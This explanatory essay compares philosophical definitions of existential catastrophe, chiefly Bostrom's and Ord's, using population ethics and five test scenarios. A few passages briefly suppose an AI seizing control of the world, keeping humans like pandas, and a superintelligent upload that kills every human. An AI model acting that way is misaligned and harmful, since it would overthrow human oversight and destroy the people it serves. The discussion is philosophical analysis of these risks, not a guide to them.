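# Value judgments in definitions of existential catastrophe

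## What a definition of existential catastrophe has to decide

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's future. The clearest example is human extinction, but most definitions also cover some events that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that never ends. An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. It now appears in writing on nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence. Scholars broadly agree on the central cases but disagree about the limits of the concept, largely because judging that a future with people in it has been destroyed requires some standard of what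 a good future would have held.

### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

Many writers use "existential risk" for both the event and its probability, which can make their estimates hard to interpret. Convergence Analysis cites a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each global pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any danger of extinction, which is implausible because every global pandemic carries at least a little. Millett and Snyder-Beattie presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause extinction.

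In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi write that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. It is not necessary because a powerful artificial intelligence might take control of the world, produce a future of almost no value, and keep some humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas. It is not sufficient because *Homo sapiens* might slowly evolve into a different species that is no worse, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Humanity must also end some day, if only because the universe will run down, so definitions that mention extinction usually add the word "premature".

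A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which recovery may be possible. The term has no single precise definition, as the review *Extinction of the human species* notes, but most versions refer to deaths or damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Existential risk is not a subset if deaths and economic damage are the only measures of catastrophe. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a lasting dystopia could arise with little of either, which would make it an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

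### Evaluative, descriptive and thin definitions

Calling a life "ruined" requires a value judgment that calling someone "poisoned" does not. Two chemists with opposite ideas about how to live can test whether someone has swallowed arsenic and get the same result. But two people can know every fact about a surgeon who gave up medicine to live as a hermit and still disagree about whether that life is ruined, because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

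Definitions of existential catastrophe can be evaluative or descriptive. An evaluative definition uses a word such as "desirable" or "value", so applying it requires judging what is good or bad. Bostrom's best-known definition, which refers to lost potential for "desirable future development", is evaluative. A descriptive definition requires no such judgment. The only purely descriptive definition Greaves finds in use is premature extinction, which she thinks is too narrow.

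A thin definition rests on as few contested value judgments as possible. Candidates include extinction alone, a death toll, or a list of named outcomes. A definition can be thin without being descriptive, or descriptive without being thin. "A future that is terrible for everyone in it" is evaluative, but few people would dispute that such a future is worth preventing. Anyone can apply a death toll by counting, but choosing to count deaths and leave out, say, the loss of freedom is a value judgment made in writing the definition.

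The wording matters because people who disagree about what a good future would be may still want to agree on what to prevent. Greaves expects even people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad to regard a worldwide totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. Under a descriptive definition, people can agree on which events qualify and still disagree about how bad those events are, whereas under an evaluative definition they agree that any existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves sees no clear advantage either way. A shared list of events seems more useful for a treaty, though a shared measure of badness may be more useful for ranking moral priorities.

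The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that assumptions that began as rules of thumb have become fixed in the vocabulary and now steer discussion away from direct estimates of expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

### Four views in the background

Four positions recur in arguments about these definitions, and the first two concern how to compare populations of different sizes.

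Totalism is the view that an outcome is better when it has a greater sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. On this view, adding happy people makes the world better, other things being equal, and premature extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents so many good lives.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The introductory article *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people". On this view, killing people is still bad for the people killed, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss to anyone.

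A world of 100 people, each with a well-being of 10, has a total well-being of 1,000. Adding another 100 people at 10, without affecting the first group, raises the total to 2,000. A totalist therefore judges the larger world better, but a typical person-affecting theorist judges it no better, because nobody in the original group has gained anything.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Greaves's *Population axiology* reviews the main theories and finds each open to serious objections. Totalism, for example, implies that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent lives. Impossibility theorems prove that no theory can satisfy certain combinations of attractive conditions. A definition that assumes totalism is true, or that it is false, therefore rests on a disputed claim.

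Transhumanism is the view that there is value in using technology to go beyond present human biology, for example by extending life or enhancing the mind. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) quotes a passage in which Bostrom calls human nature "a half-baked beginning" that people can learn to reshape.

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. Its defenders rely on how large that future could be. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill, Thornley gives the example that even a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, at ten billion lives per century, means 100 trillion expected lives. Plain longtermism is the weaker view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) roughly put it in *Essays on Longtermism*.

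Strong longtermism does not require totalism. Thornley explains that a person-affecting view makes extinction matter less but still gives us reason to prevent a far future full of bad lives.

### Five places where values enter

A definition of existential catastrophe has to decide who counts as humanity. In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living human beings. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes three cases in which the species survives but humanity arguably does not: a disaster leaves one man and one woman who can never rebuild the population, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or every human life becomes wretched. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Greaves instead reads "humanity" as short for Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life, arguing that humans are special because of their intelligence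 and sentience, not their species.

A related question is whose good matters. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, but *Are existential risks just about humanity* stresses that he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. Including animals could greatly change the result. Some people hold that humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be good on balance.

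A definition of existential catastrophe has to decide what is lost, which might be lives, well-being, freedom, knowledge or the chance of achieving something later. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and people's meaningful influence over their collective future. They acknowledge that calling a loss of influence existential requires normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

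The word "potential" raises the same difficulty more sharply. Torres contrasts a transhumanist, who thinks humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman and ever more productive, with an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. More information about technology or prehistory would not settle their disagreement, and Torres denies that any fact could.

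A definition has to decide how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" of the future's value might mean 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. Convergence Analysis prefers "the vast majority" of humanity's potential and puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category.

The cut-off can affect what people decide. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction by terrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian controls that make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without those controls has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of zero, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. A 5% loss falls far below any usual threshold for existential catastrophe, so someone who looked only at existential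 risk would choose the government, even though it is the worse option by expected value.

A definition has to decide whether the loss must be permanent. One form of permanence is lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. Whether a given loss is permanent is partly a question of fact, and it is hard to answer because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not show that it never will. Whether to require permanence at all is a question of value. Torres objects that a strict reading excludes a civilisation that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. Greaves considers a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of value equals that of extinction, though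 it is over within a century. But Greaves is inclined to exclude this case, mainly to keep attention on realistic dangers, so her preferred definition requires permanence.

A definition of existential catastrophe has to decide what to compare an outcome with. Ord gives the example of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing now and is no worse off than the day before, but the loss may be catastrophic when measured against the adult the child could have become. A society can likewise look unharmed compared with its past but ruined compared with the best future open to it.

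Measuring the size of a loss also requires a zero point. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction. Greaves makes the comparison exact by using immediate, painless extinction as the zero point. Suppose humanity's expected future is worth 100 units more than such an extinction, and some event leaves only 20 of those units. The event has destroyed 80% of the value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. This method works only if extinction would be a great loss. If someone thinks extinction would be no loss, they have no lost value to take a fraction of, and Greaves accepts that they need another benchmark.

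### Five test scenarios

The scenarios below specify the facts. If two people agree on those facts but classify a case differently, the difference must come from their definitions or their values.

1. *Painless extinction.* Humanity dies out soon. Everyone dies at once, without pain, fear or warning, and no other intelligent beings take humanity's place.

2. *Lasting low-technology society.* People live well and fairly on Earth for a billion years, until the planet becomes uninhabitable. They have art, friendship and good government but develop little new technology, so they never settle space or greatly change their own biology.

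3. *Dictatorship with a small chance of escape.* An oppressive regime takes over the whole world, and most people live badly under it. There is a 1% chance that someone will ever overthrow it. Otherwise it lasts as long as humanity does. The scenario follows an example in Greaves's paper.

4. *Non-human successors.* Conscious beings that are not human, whether machines or a new species, gradually and peacefully replace humans. They flourish, they care about one another, and they carry on with science and the arts. Eventually no human being is left.

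5. *Great loss followed by recovery.* A war kills half of humanity, about four billion people at the present population. The survivors need three centuries to rebuild. After that, civilisation is as rich and free as it was before the war, and its long-term prospects are as good.

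## Bostrom's definition: lost potential for desirable development

Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and reworded the definition in 2013. The two versions use different standards for when a surviving humanity has lost its potential. The 2002 standard centres on whether humanity becomes posthuman, and the 2013 standard on whether it reaches a very high level of technology and then uses it well.

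### From "potential" to "desirable future development"

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that an "adverse outcome" would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal outcome need not kill anyone. A life sentence in prison is terminal because it permanently closes off most of the life the prisoner hoped for. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrific but endurable, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

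The word "potential" by itself covers bad possibilities as well as good ones. Humanity has the potential to run torture camps on other planets, and an event that permanently removed this ability would curtail humanity's potential without making anything worse. The 2002 definition excludes such an event only because it includes the word "adverse".

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) makes the value judgment explicit. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" applies only to outcomes in which intelligent life survives, so any premature extinction counts. Greaves turns this definition of risk into one of existential catastrophe by treating the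 threatened outcomes as the catastrophe.

The two papers also differ over whose standards matter. In 2002 Bostrom describes the victims of a terminal outcome as having far less potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to", which suggests that people's own hopes set the standard. In 2013 he asks for an "ethically warranted assignment of value", under which a population could be content with its future and still have lost most of what was worth having.

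### The two classifications

Each paper divides existential risks into four kinds. In 2002 Bostrom called them bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and distinguished most of them by what happens to "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours. In 2013 he referred instead to technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

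| 2002 category | Test in 2002 | Closest class in 2013 | Test in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but with very little of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way |
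| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination | Maturity begins well but is bound to decay, or later events ruin it |

Bostrom's 2002 category of "whimpers" has no single counterpart in his 2013 classification. One of the 2002 examples is evolutionary competition among future minds, which might favour ruthless efficiency over everything people value. In the 2013 classification, this is a flawed realization, because the cause of the civilisation's decline is present from the start. Conquest by hostile aliens, another whimper, is classed as subsequent ruination.

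Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity as the benchmark weakens the definition's tie to transhumanism. Under the 2002 categories, a world of unenhanced people who can never become posthuman is a crunch, however happy they are. Technological maturity is a level of capability, and Bostrom says a mature civilisation need not use all its technologies, or even have built them, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly. Ordinary human beings who could redesign their bodies but preferred not to would therefore qualify as technologically mature. Some of the earlier outlook remains, since Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

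Permanent stagnation has three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation rises and falls many times over a very long series of cycles. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. The cause could be a world government that blocks new technology, but the 2002 paper also lists "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity is too difficult. In that case nobody has done anything wrong, and there may be no specific event to call a catastrophe.

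### Technological maturity as a stand-in for value

Bostrom's 2013 definition is evaluative, but he writes that two of the four classes under it, human extinction and permanent stagnation, have "purely descriptive criteria", whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require value judgments. Engineers could in principle establish whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity without considering whether its members were happy. Bostrom compares the overall concept to democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, but there may be harder cases that are impossible to classify without a value judgment.

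Bostrom uses a technological test because he expects advanced technology to make an enormous amount of value possible. A mature civilisation could settle space, use matter and energy far more efficiently, and support "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". He therefore calls losing the chance to reach maturity a "prima facie enormous loss", one that appears enormous unless some further consideration shows otherwise.

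In the general method Greaves describes, someone starts with an evaluative definition and replaces part of it with descriptive language that they think picks out the important real cases. The replacement depends on that person's beliefs about facts and values, so someone with other beliefs may see a large difference between the two definitions.

Bostrom's four classes cover every case that his headline definition covers, but they can also include futures that the definition would leave out. If an event destroys nearly all of humanity's potential for desirable development, then humanity dies out early, survives without reaching maturity, or reaches maturity in a condition that is bad or bound to become bad. Each of these outcomes belongs to one of the four classes.

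Someone might think that the best things in life are friendship, justice, worship and art, and that people can have them in full with moderate technology. For this person, a future without technological maturity might realise most of what is desirable, but Bostrom would still classify it as permanent stagnation. The anarcho-primitivist whom Torres describes would go further and regard the approach to maturity as the disaster.

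A second gap is that the headline definition requires the destruction of humanity's potential, while the definition of permanent stagnation requires only that humanity never reaches technological maturity. If humanity could develop advanced technology over several centuries of work, but every generation freely decided against it, humanity would count as permanently stagnant even though its potential was unused rather than destroyed.

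In what Bostrom calls flawed realization, a civilisation reaches maturity but is "dismally" and "irremediably" flawed. It is dismally flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right. One of his examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have replaced biological beings but have no conscious experience. Another is a world full of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. He also allows that a future with vast numbers of very happy minds could be flawed if it lacked some other crucial ingredient of value.

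Bostrom's definition compares a future with the best that was attainable, so a future could be better than any society in history and still be an existential catastrophe. Whether a future lacks something important depends on the correct theory of value. Bostrom notes that if helping wild animals matters a great deal, a mature civilisation that never helped them could be a flawed realization. He thinks people will agree about some cases, such as a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers go unused.

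### The argument for priority

Bostrom's argument that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than almost anything else relies on assumptions about value as well as his definition. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, and that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He also assumes that the value of a life of given length and quality does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Together, these assumptions come close to totalism. He presents them as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, says they could be relaxed, and declines to settle any basic dispute about value.

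If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, the total is 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the accessible universe is 10^34 years of life. If most future minds run on computers, his lower estimate rises to 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

With the smallest of these figures, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) is worth a hundred million (10^8) lives. With the largest, almost any reduction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Even if the estimate of 10^52 has only a 1% chance of being right, a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth 10^30 expected lives. (Bostrom gives a lower figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but the product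 is 10^30.) He acknowledges unresolved problems in this reasoning, particularly with infinite values and extremely small probabilities.

This arithmetic is not part of the definition. A person who discounts the future by 1% a year gives a life a thousand years from now about 1/23,000 of the weight of a life today. They would therefore reject the argument for overwhelming priority, but could still use Bostrom's four classes to sort outcomes. Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

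Bostrom also offers reasons for concern that do not depend on adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for a more just society, the growth of knowledge, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom argues that an existential catastrophe would end this project or drastically narrow it. He adds that we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us.

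These reasons support preventing extinction more firmly than preventing stagnation. Extinction by disaster kills everyone alive, which is bad on nearly every moral view, and it ends Adams's project completely. A technological plateau need not hurt anyone, and most of the project could continue. The forum essay *existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus on* similarly argues that many more moral theories give us reason to prevent extinction and collapse than to prevent plateauing and flawed realization. This seems right about plateauing, but it is less convincing about flawed realization, which includes futures full of misery as well as futures that merely fall short of the best.

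Bostrom argues that people who hold a person-affecting view also have reason to care about whether civilisation reaches maturity. In a mature civilisation, individuals might live for billions of years, either as software or in bodies that technology can repair indefinitely. If some people alive today could have such lives, failing to reach maturity would be a huge loss to them, even without counting the value of creating new people.

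The reply has a surprising consequence, which Bostrom had already noticed in 2002. If a desirable future includes the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity that takes eighty years comes too late for nearly all of them. Without a breakthrough in life extension or the wide use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), that delay would be a shriek, and the 150,000 deaths a day at the time would be part of a disaster already under way. He says this conclusion depends on a deep problem about value, which he leaves open.

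### The lasting low-technology society

In scenario 2, people live well and fairly on Earth for a billion years but never develop much new technology. This is plateauing, a form of permanent stagnation, under the 2013 classification and a crunch under the 2002 one. It therefore belongs to the same general category as painless extinction. Taken literally, the 2013 test for extinction also covers scenario 2, because "premature" there means "before reaching technological maturity", and the people still have not reached maturity when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

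In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to this result as part of a wider charge of techno-utopianism. They compare extinction in a nuclear war with a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. They write that both are existential risks and "worst-case outcomes for humanity" on Bostrom's definition, and that many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. They repeat the objection in the book-chapter version of the paper (Cremer and Kemp 2024).

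The best reply is that two things can belong to one category without being equally bad, as shoplifting and bank robbery are both theft. Bostrom also does not describe every existential catastrophe as a worst case. He classifies risks partly by severity and says the scale could extend beyond death to a "hellish" level, although he does not explore it. And because he calls the loss of technological maturity only a "prima facie" loss, someone could still argue that a particular plateau would not be so bad.

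This answers the charge of strict equivalence but not the worry behind it. Bostrom also writes that the three classes other than extinction are "of comparable seriousness" to it, and his own figures show why he might think so. If a billion people at a time live in the society of scenario 2, it will contain 10^16 lives, immensely more than extinction would leave. But that is only one part in 10^36 of a possible 10^52 lives, so scenario 2 loses almost as much of that larger future as extinction does.

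The disagreement is therefore largely about what to compare the society with. Scenario 2 is a great success compared with extinction, but almost a total failure compared with a universe full of flourishing digital minds. A totalist who accepts the larger estimates can agree that scenario 2 is much better than extinction and still think it loses nearly as much value as extinction would. Someone who doesn't count the absence of additional happy people as a loss has no reason to agree.

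Scenario 2 also fits awkwardly with Bostrom's account of severity. He says an existential risk has at least "crushing" severity, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Nobody in scenario 2 has a crushed life in the ordinary sense, and many live better than people do today. Their lives are crushed only compared with the lives they or others could have had in a mature civilisation.

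Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom builds in a particular moral view by defining desirable futures as technological maturity, though they credit him with being open about his values. Their description is half right, because Bostrom allows that a technologically mature civilisation can be dismally flawed. But he does treat maturity as necessary for avoiding existential catastrophe, so every permanently low-technology future counts as an existential catastrophe by definition.

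The exclusion matters in discussions of how dangerous technology is. Bostrom warned in 2002 against blaming technology for existential risks, arguing that without it our chances of avoiding them would be "nil". He acknowledged that this follows from his definition, which already counts a failure to develop technological civilisation as an existential disaster. The argument therefore does not show whether a low-technology society would be safer from plague, war or tyranny. Cremer and Kemp object that the framework leaves humanity only two possible outcomes, maturity or catastrophe, so if maturity depends on a dangerous technology, giving up that technology can never lead to lasting success.

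Someone who finds the verdict on scenario 2 unacceptable can still keep the 2013 headline definition, including the phrase "desirable future development". They can deny that such development requires technological maturity and judge each plateau by what life on it would be like.

### Maxipok

In both papers, Bostrom recommends a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it for decisions that people make out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He describes it as at best "a rule of thumb", because there are other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. The rule is meant to direct limited generosity towards the work that does the most good.

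Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Every action leaves some small chance of sudden extinction, so the worst case always includes it. As Bostrom points out, people following maximin should therefore do whatever they would enjoy most if the end were near.

Because maxipok divides all outcomes into two groups, how we classify scenario 2 can change what the rule recommends. Suppose one policy gives a 50% chance of a flourishing mature civilisation and a 50% chance of scenario 2. Another gives a 51% chance of the flourishing civilisation and a 49% chance of painless extinction. If scenario 2 counts as an existential catastrophe, maxipok recommends the second policy, because its chance of an OK outcome is one percentage point higher.

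A totalist who expects the flourishing civilisation to contain 10^52 lives will agree, since 1% of that number is far greater than all the lives in scenario 2. Someone who places great value on a good Earth-bound future will think the choice reckless. If this kind of plateau counted as an OK outcome, maxipok would favour the other policy, because that policy would have a 100% chance of an OK outcome, compared with 51% for this one. MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok even as a rule of thumb.

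### Uncertainty about what is desirable

Bostrom does not claim to know which futures are best. In 2002 he admits that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, although he thinks some would count on most reasonable interpretations. In 2013 he treats this ignorance as itself a source of risk. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and writes that even if everyone agreed on a wish, humanity would still risk choosing a future that only seemed the most desirable.

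Bostrom therefore counts a situation as an existential risk if we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if in fact it would not be. His example is an event that reduces biodiversity but affects nobody's interests. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but are sure that losing it would not be good, we have reason to avoid the loss.

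The condition that the event would not be good does not hold for a technological plateau, because some people believe that a permanent limit on technology would be good. They can also argue that if we do not know whether a technologically mature future would be good, reaching maturity might be the existentially bad outcome.

Bostrom's stronger argument is for keeping options open. Since we may be confused about our ultimate aims, he recommends preserving and improving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. He hopes for a future with wiser judgment, better cooperation and more powerful technology, reached without corrupting people's values. Ideally, humanity would even gain the means to end its own existence, in case long and careful deliberation led to the unlikely conclusion that this was best.

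People can value technological maturity for the options it preserves, even if they do not love technology. A mature civilisation could decide to live simply, but a society that has permanently lost the ability to advance could not decide to become mature. This argument is strong against a plateau that a world government enforces or that exhausted resources make inescapable. It is weaker against a society that repeatedly declines further development but remains able to pursue it, because that society has closed off much less.

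Keeping options open does not require rapid progress. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-flight, which cannot hover indefinitely and needs enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity. But he adds that the shortest route may not be the best one, and that some technologies might doom any civilisation that discovers them before it has enough insight and coordination.

### Verdicts on the remaining scenarios

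Painless extinction (scenario 1) is an existential catastrophe in both papers, but for slightly different reasons. In 2002 Bostrom makes an exception: if it were better not to exist, as the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued, then humanity's voluntary extinction would not be an existential disaster. He says his definition of bangs rests on the implicit assumption that being alive is no worse than not existing. In 2013 he drops the exception. All premature extinction counts, even though some theories of value may find particular cases "relatively benign". Under the 2013 definition, someone can therefore correctly call an event an existential catastrophe and still welcome it without contradiction.

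The dictatorship with a small chance of escape (scenario 3) almost certainly counts as an existential catastrophe. If the regime blocks technological progress until humanity ends, the result is permanent stagnation. If it reaches technological maturity and keeps most people in misery, the result is a flawed realization. But Bostrom requires the loss to be permanent, and the 1% chance of escape means nobody can know at the time of the takeover whether it will be. On one reading, the classification depends on the outcome, so the takeover has a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe. On another, the takeover may count from the start, because Bostrom says a flaw is irremediable if people cannot "feasibly" correct it, and a 1% chance may be too small to make correction feasible. On either reading, the takeover poses an enormous existential risk.

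The peaceful replacement of humans by non-human successors (scenario 4) does not count as extinction. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The successors fit this definition. If they go on to reach technological maturity and use it well, no existential catastrophe has occurred. If they stop advancing, they are in the same position as the people of scenario 2.

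Consciousness matters to this verdict only through the value judgment involved in calling a future a flawed realization. Machines with no conscious experience could develop science and technology, and so could count as "humanity" in Bostrom's sense, but he regards a future containing only such machines as a flawed realization. Greaves includes sentience in her reading of "humanity", so for her, replacing humans with these machines would be an extinction.

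Torres gives a violent version of the scenario. A religious extremist's mind becomes the first to run on a computer, copies itself, grows superintelligent and kills every human being. The copies then settle the cosmos and live happily. If "potential" means what transhumanists take it to mean, the 2002 definition implies that no existential disaster has happened, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled its potential. Torres finds this unacceptable and tentatively suggests defining the threatened group as the present population or any future population "that we care about". The scenario would then count as an existential disaster, but who belongs to the threatened group would depend on a value judgment.

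The war that kills half of humanity (scenario 5) is not an existential catastrophe, even though four billion people die, because civilisation fully recovers and its long-term prospects are as good as before. Bostrom would have called it endurable in 2002, and in 2013 he describes even a delay of several million years on the way to a good cosmic future as "brief". The classification could change if "desirable" were defined to give special weight to the people alive now. Without some way of greatly extending life, none of the war's survivors would live to see the end of the three centuries of rebuilding. By the reasoning in Bostrom's eighty-year example, that delay alone could make the war an existential disaster.

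## Ord's definition: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. The definition does not mention extinction. Greaves explains that Ord thinks mentioning it would be superfluous, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord also drops the words "desirable" and "permanent", which Bostrom used in 2013, although Greaves notes that Ord still intends the loss to be permanent.

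Ord's definition still depends on a value judgment, even though it leaves out the word "desirable". Ord describes losing our potential as getting locked into "a bad set of futures", and someone has to judge which futures are bad. He offers no fixed standard for that judgment, whereas Bostrom used technological maturity. In a note that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord says he chose not to define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. People with very different ideals can therefore accept his wording and still disagree about which events it covers.

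### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and an unrecoverable collapse leaves people without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form with "little or no value".

The word "terrible" is plainly evaluative, but collapse also involves a value judgment. Cremer and Kemp take Ord's "collapse" to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture. An archaeologist could identify such a collapse without judging it good or bad, but calling it an existential catastrophe requires the further claim that people without farming could achieve very little of what matters. Cremer and Kemp object that Ord does not explain why farming, cities, writing or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom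 or equality might not consider a world of foragers ruined.

Ord's definition doesn't require total destruction. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes a collapse after which "some very minor types of flourishing" remain possible, and cases with a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague, but humanity must have very little of its potential left.

The catastrophe also does not have to be sudden. Ord dates it to the point of no return, so if this century's emissions made a fatal change in the climate inevitable, the existential catastrophe would happen this century even if people survived long afterwards. People might even want the catastrophe. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia" include a world that never recognises some grave injustice, one that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines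 that cannot feel. The inhabitants of such a world might be satisfied with it, so Ord, like Bostrom in 2013, needs a standard of value that does not depend on people's satisfaction.

Under this broad definition, Ord's best-known number, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. It also includes disasters that become inevitable within the century but take effect later. Cremer and Kemp report that the media repeatedly present it as the chance of human extinction, but if extinction made up half of the total, for example, Ord's figure for extinction would be 1 in 12.

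Scholars also use the terms loosely at times. The review *Extinction of the human species* considers only existential risks related to extinction and notes that it may use the two terms interchangeably. This ambiguity can make forecasts seem further apart than they are. The essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* mentions Ord's estimate alongside estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Both lower figures are for extinction alone, so part of the gap may exist because people were estimating different things.

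### Who counts as humanity

According to Greaves, Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something close to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". The word also includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If they disappear, so does the ability to examine the world and deliberately make it better. Animals still matter, because the value of what humanity achieves depends partly on what it does for them. A future in which people abolished cruel farming and learned to relieve the suffering of wild animals could fulfil much of humanity's potential, even if most of the benefit went to other species.

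Ord therefore emphasises moral agency, whereas Bostrom's test is the ability to develop language, science and technology. Machines that could do science but could not respond to moral reasons would be part of "humanity" for Bostrom but apparently not for Ord. Grazing animals that outlived us would not count for either, however happy they were.

### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" precise, two of which Ord discusses in a note to his book.

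On the best-case reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves compares losing potential to skipping a party where you would have met your soulmate, which permanently rules out one possible life. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, and an existential catastrophe is a drastic fall in it.

One problem with this best-case reading is that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, so the best possible future would be as good as before. Greaves points out that counting only realistic possibilities would mean appealing to probability, which the best-case reading was supposed to avoid.

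The other problem is the dictatorship with a small chance of escape. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 units, and a future spent entirely under the regime is worth 2. A future worth 100 was possible before the takeover and is still possible afterwards, because there is a 1% chance that someone will overthrow the regime. On the best-case reading, humanity has lost none of its potential, even though it will almost certainly remain in misery for the rest of its existence. Ord cannot mean this, since he counts cases with a remote chance of recovery as existential catastrophes.

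On the expected-value reading, humanity's potential is the expected value of its future. After the takeover, this is 1% of 100 plus 99% of 2, or about 3. If it was 60 before, the takeover has destroyed about 95% of humanity's potential. Greaves thinks this is the right reading, and it turns Ord's definition into one about loss of expected value.

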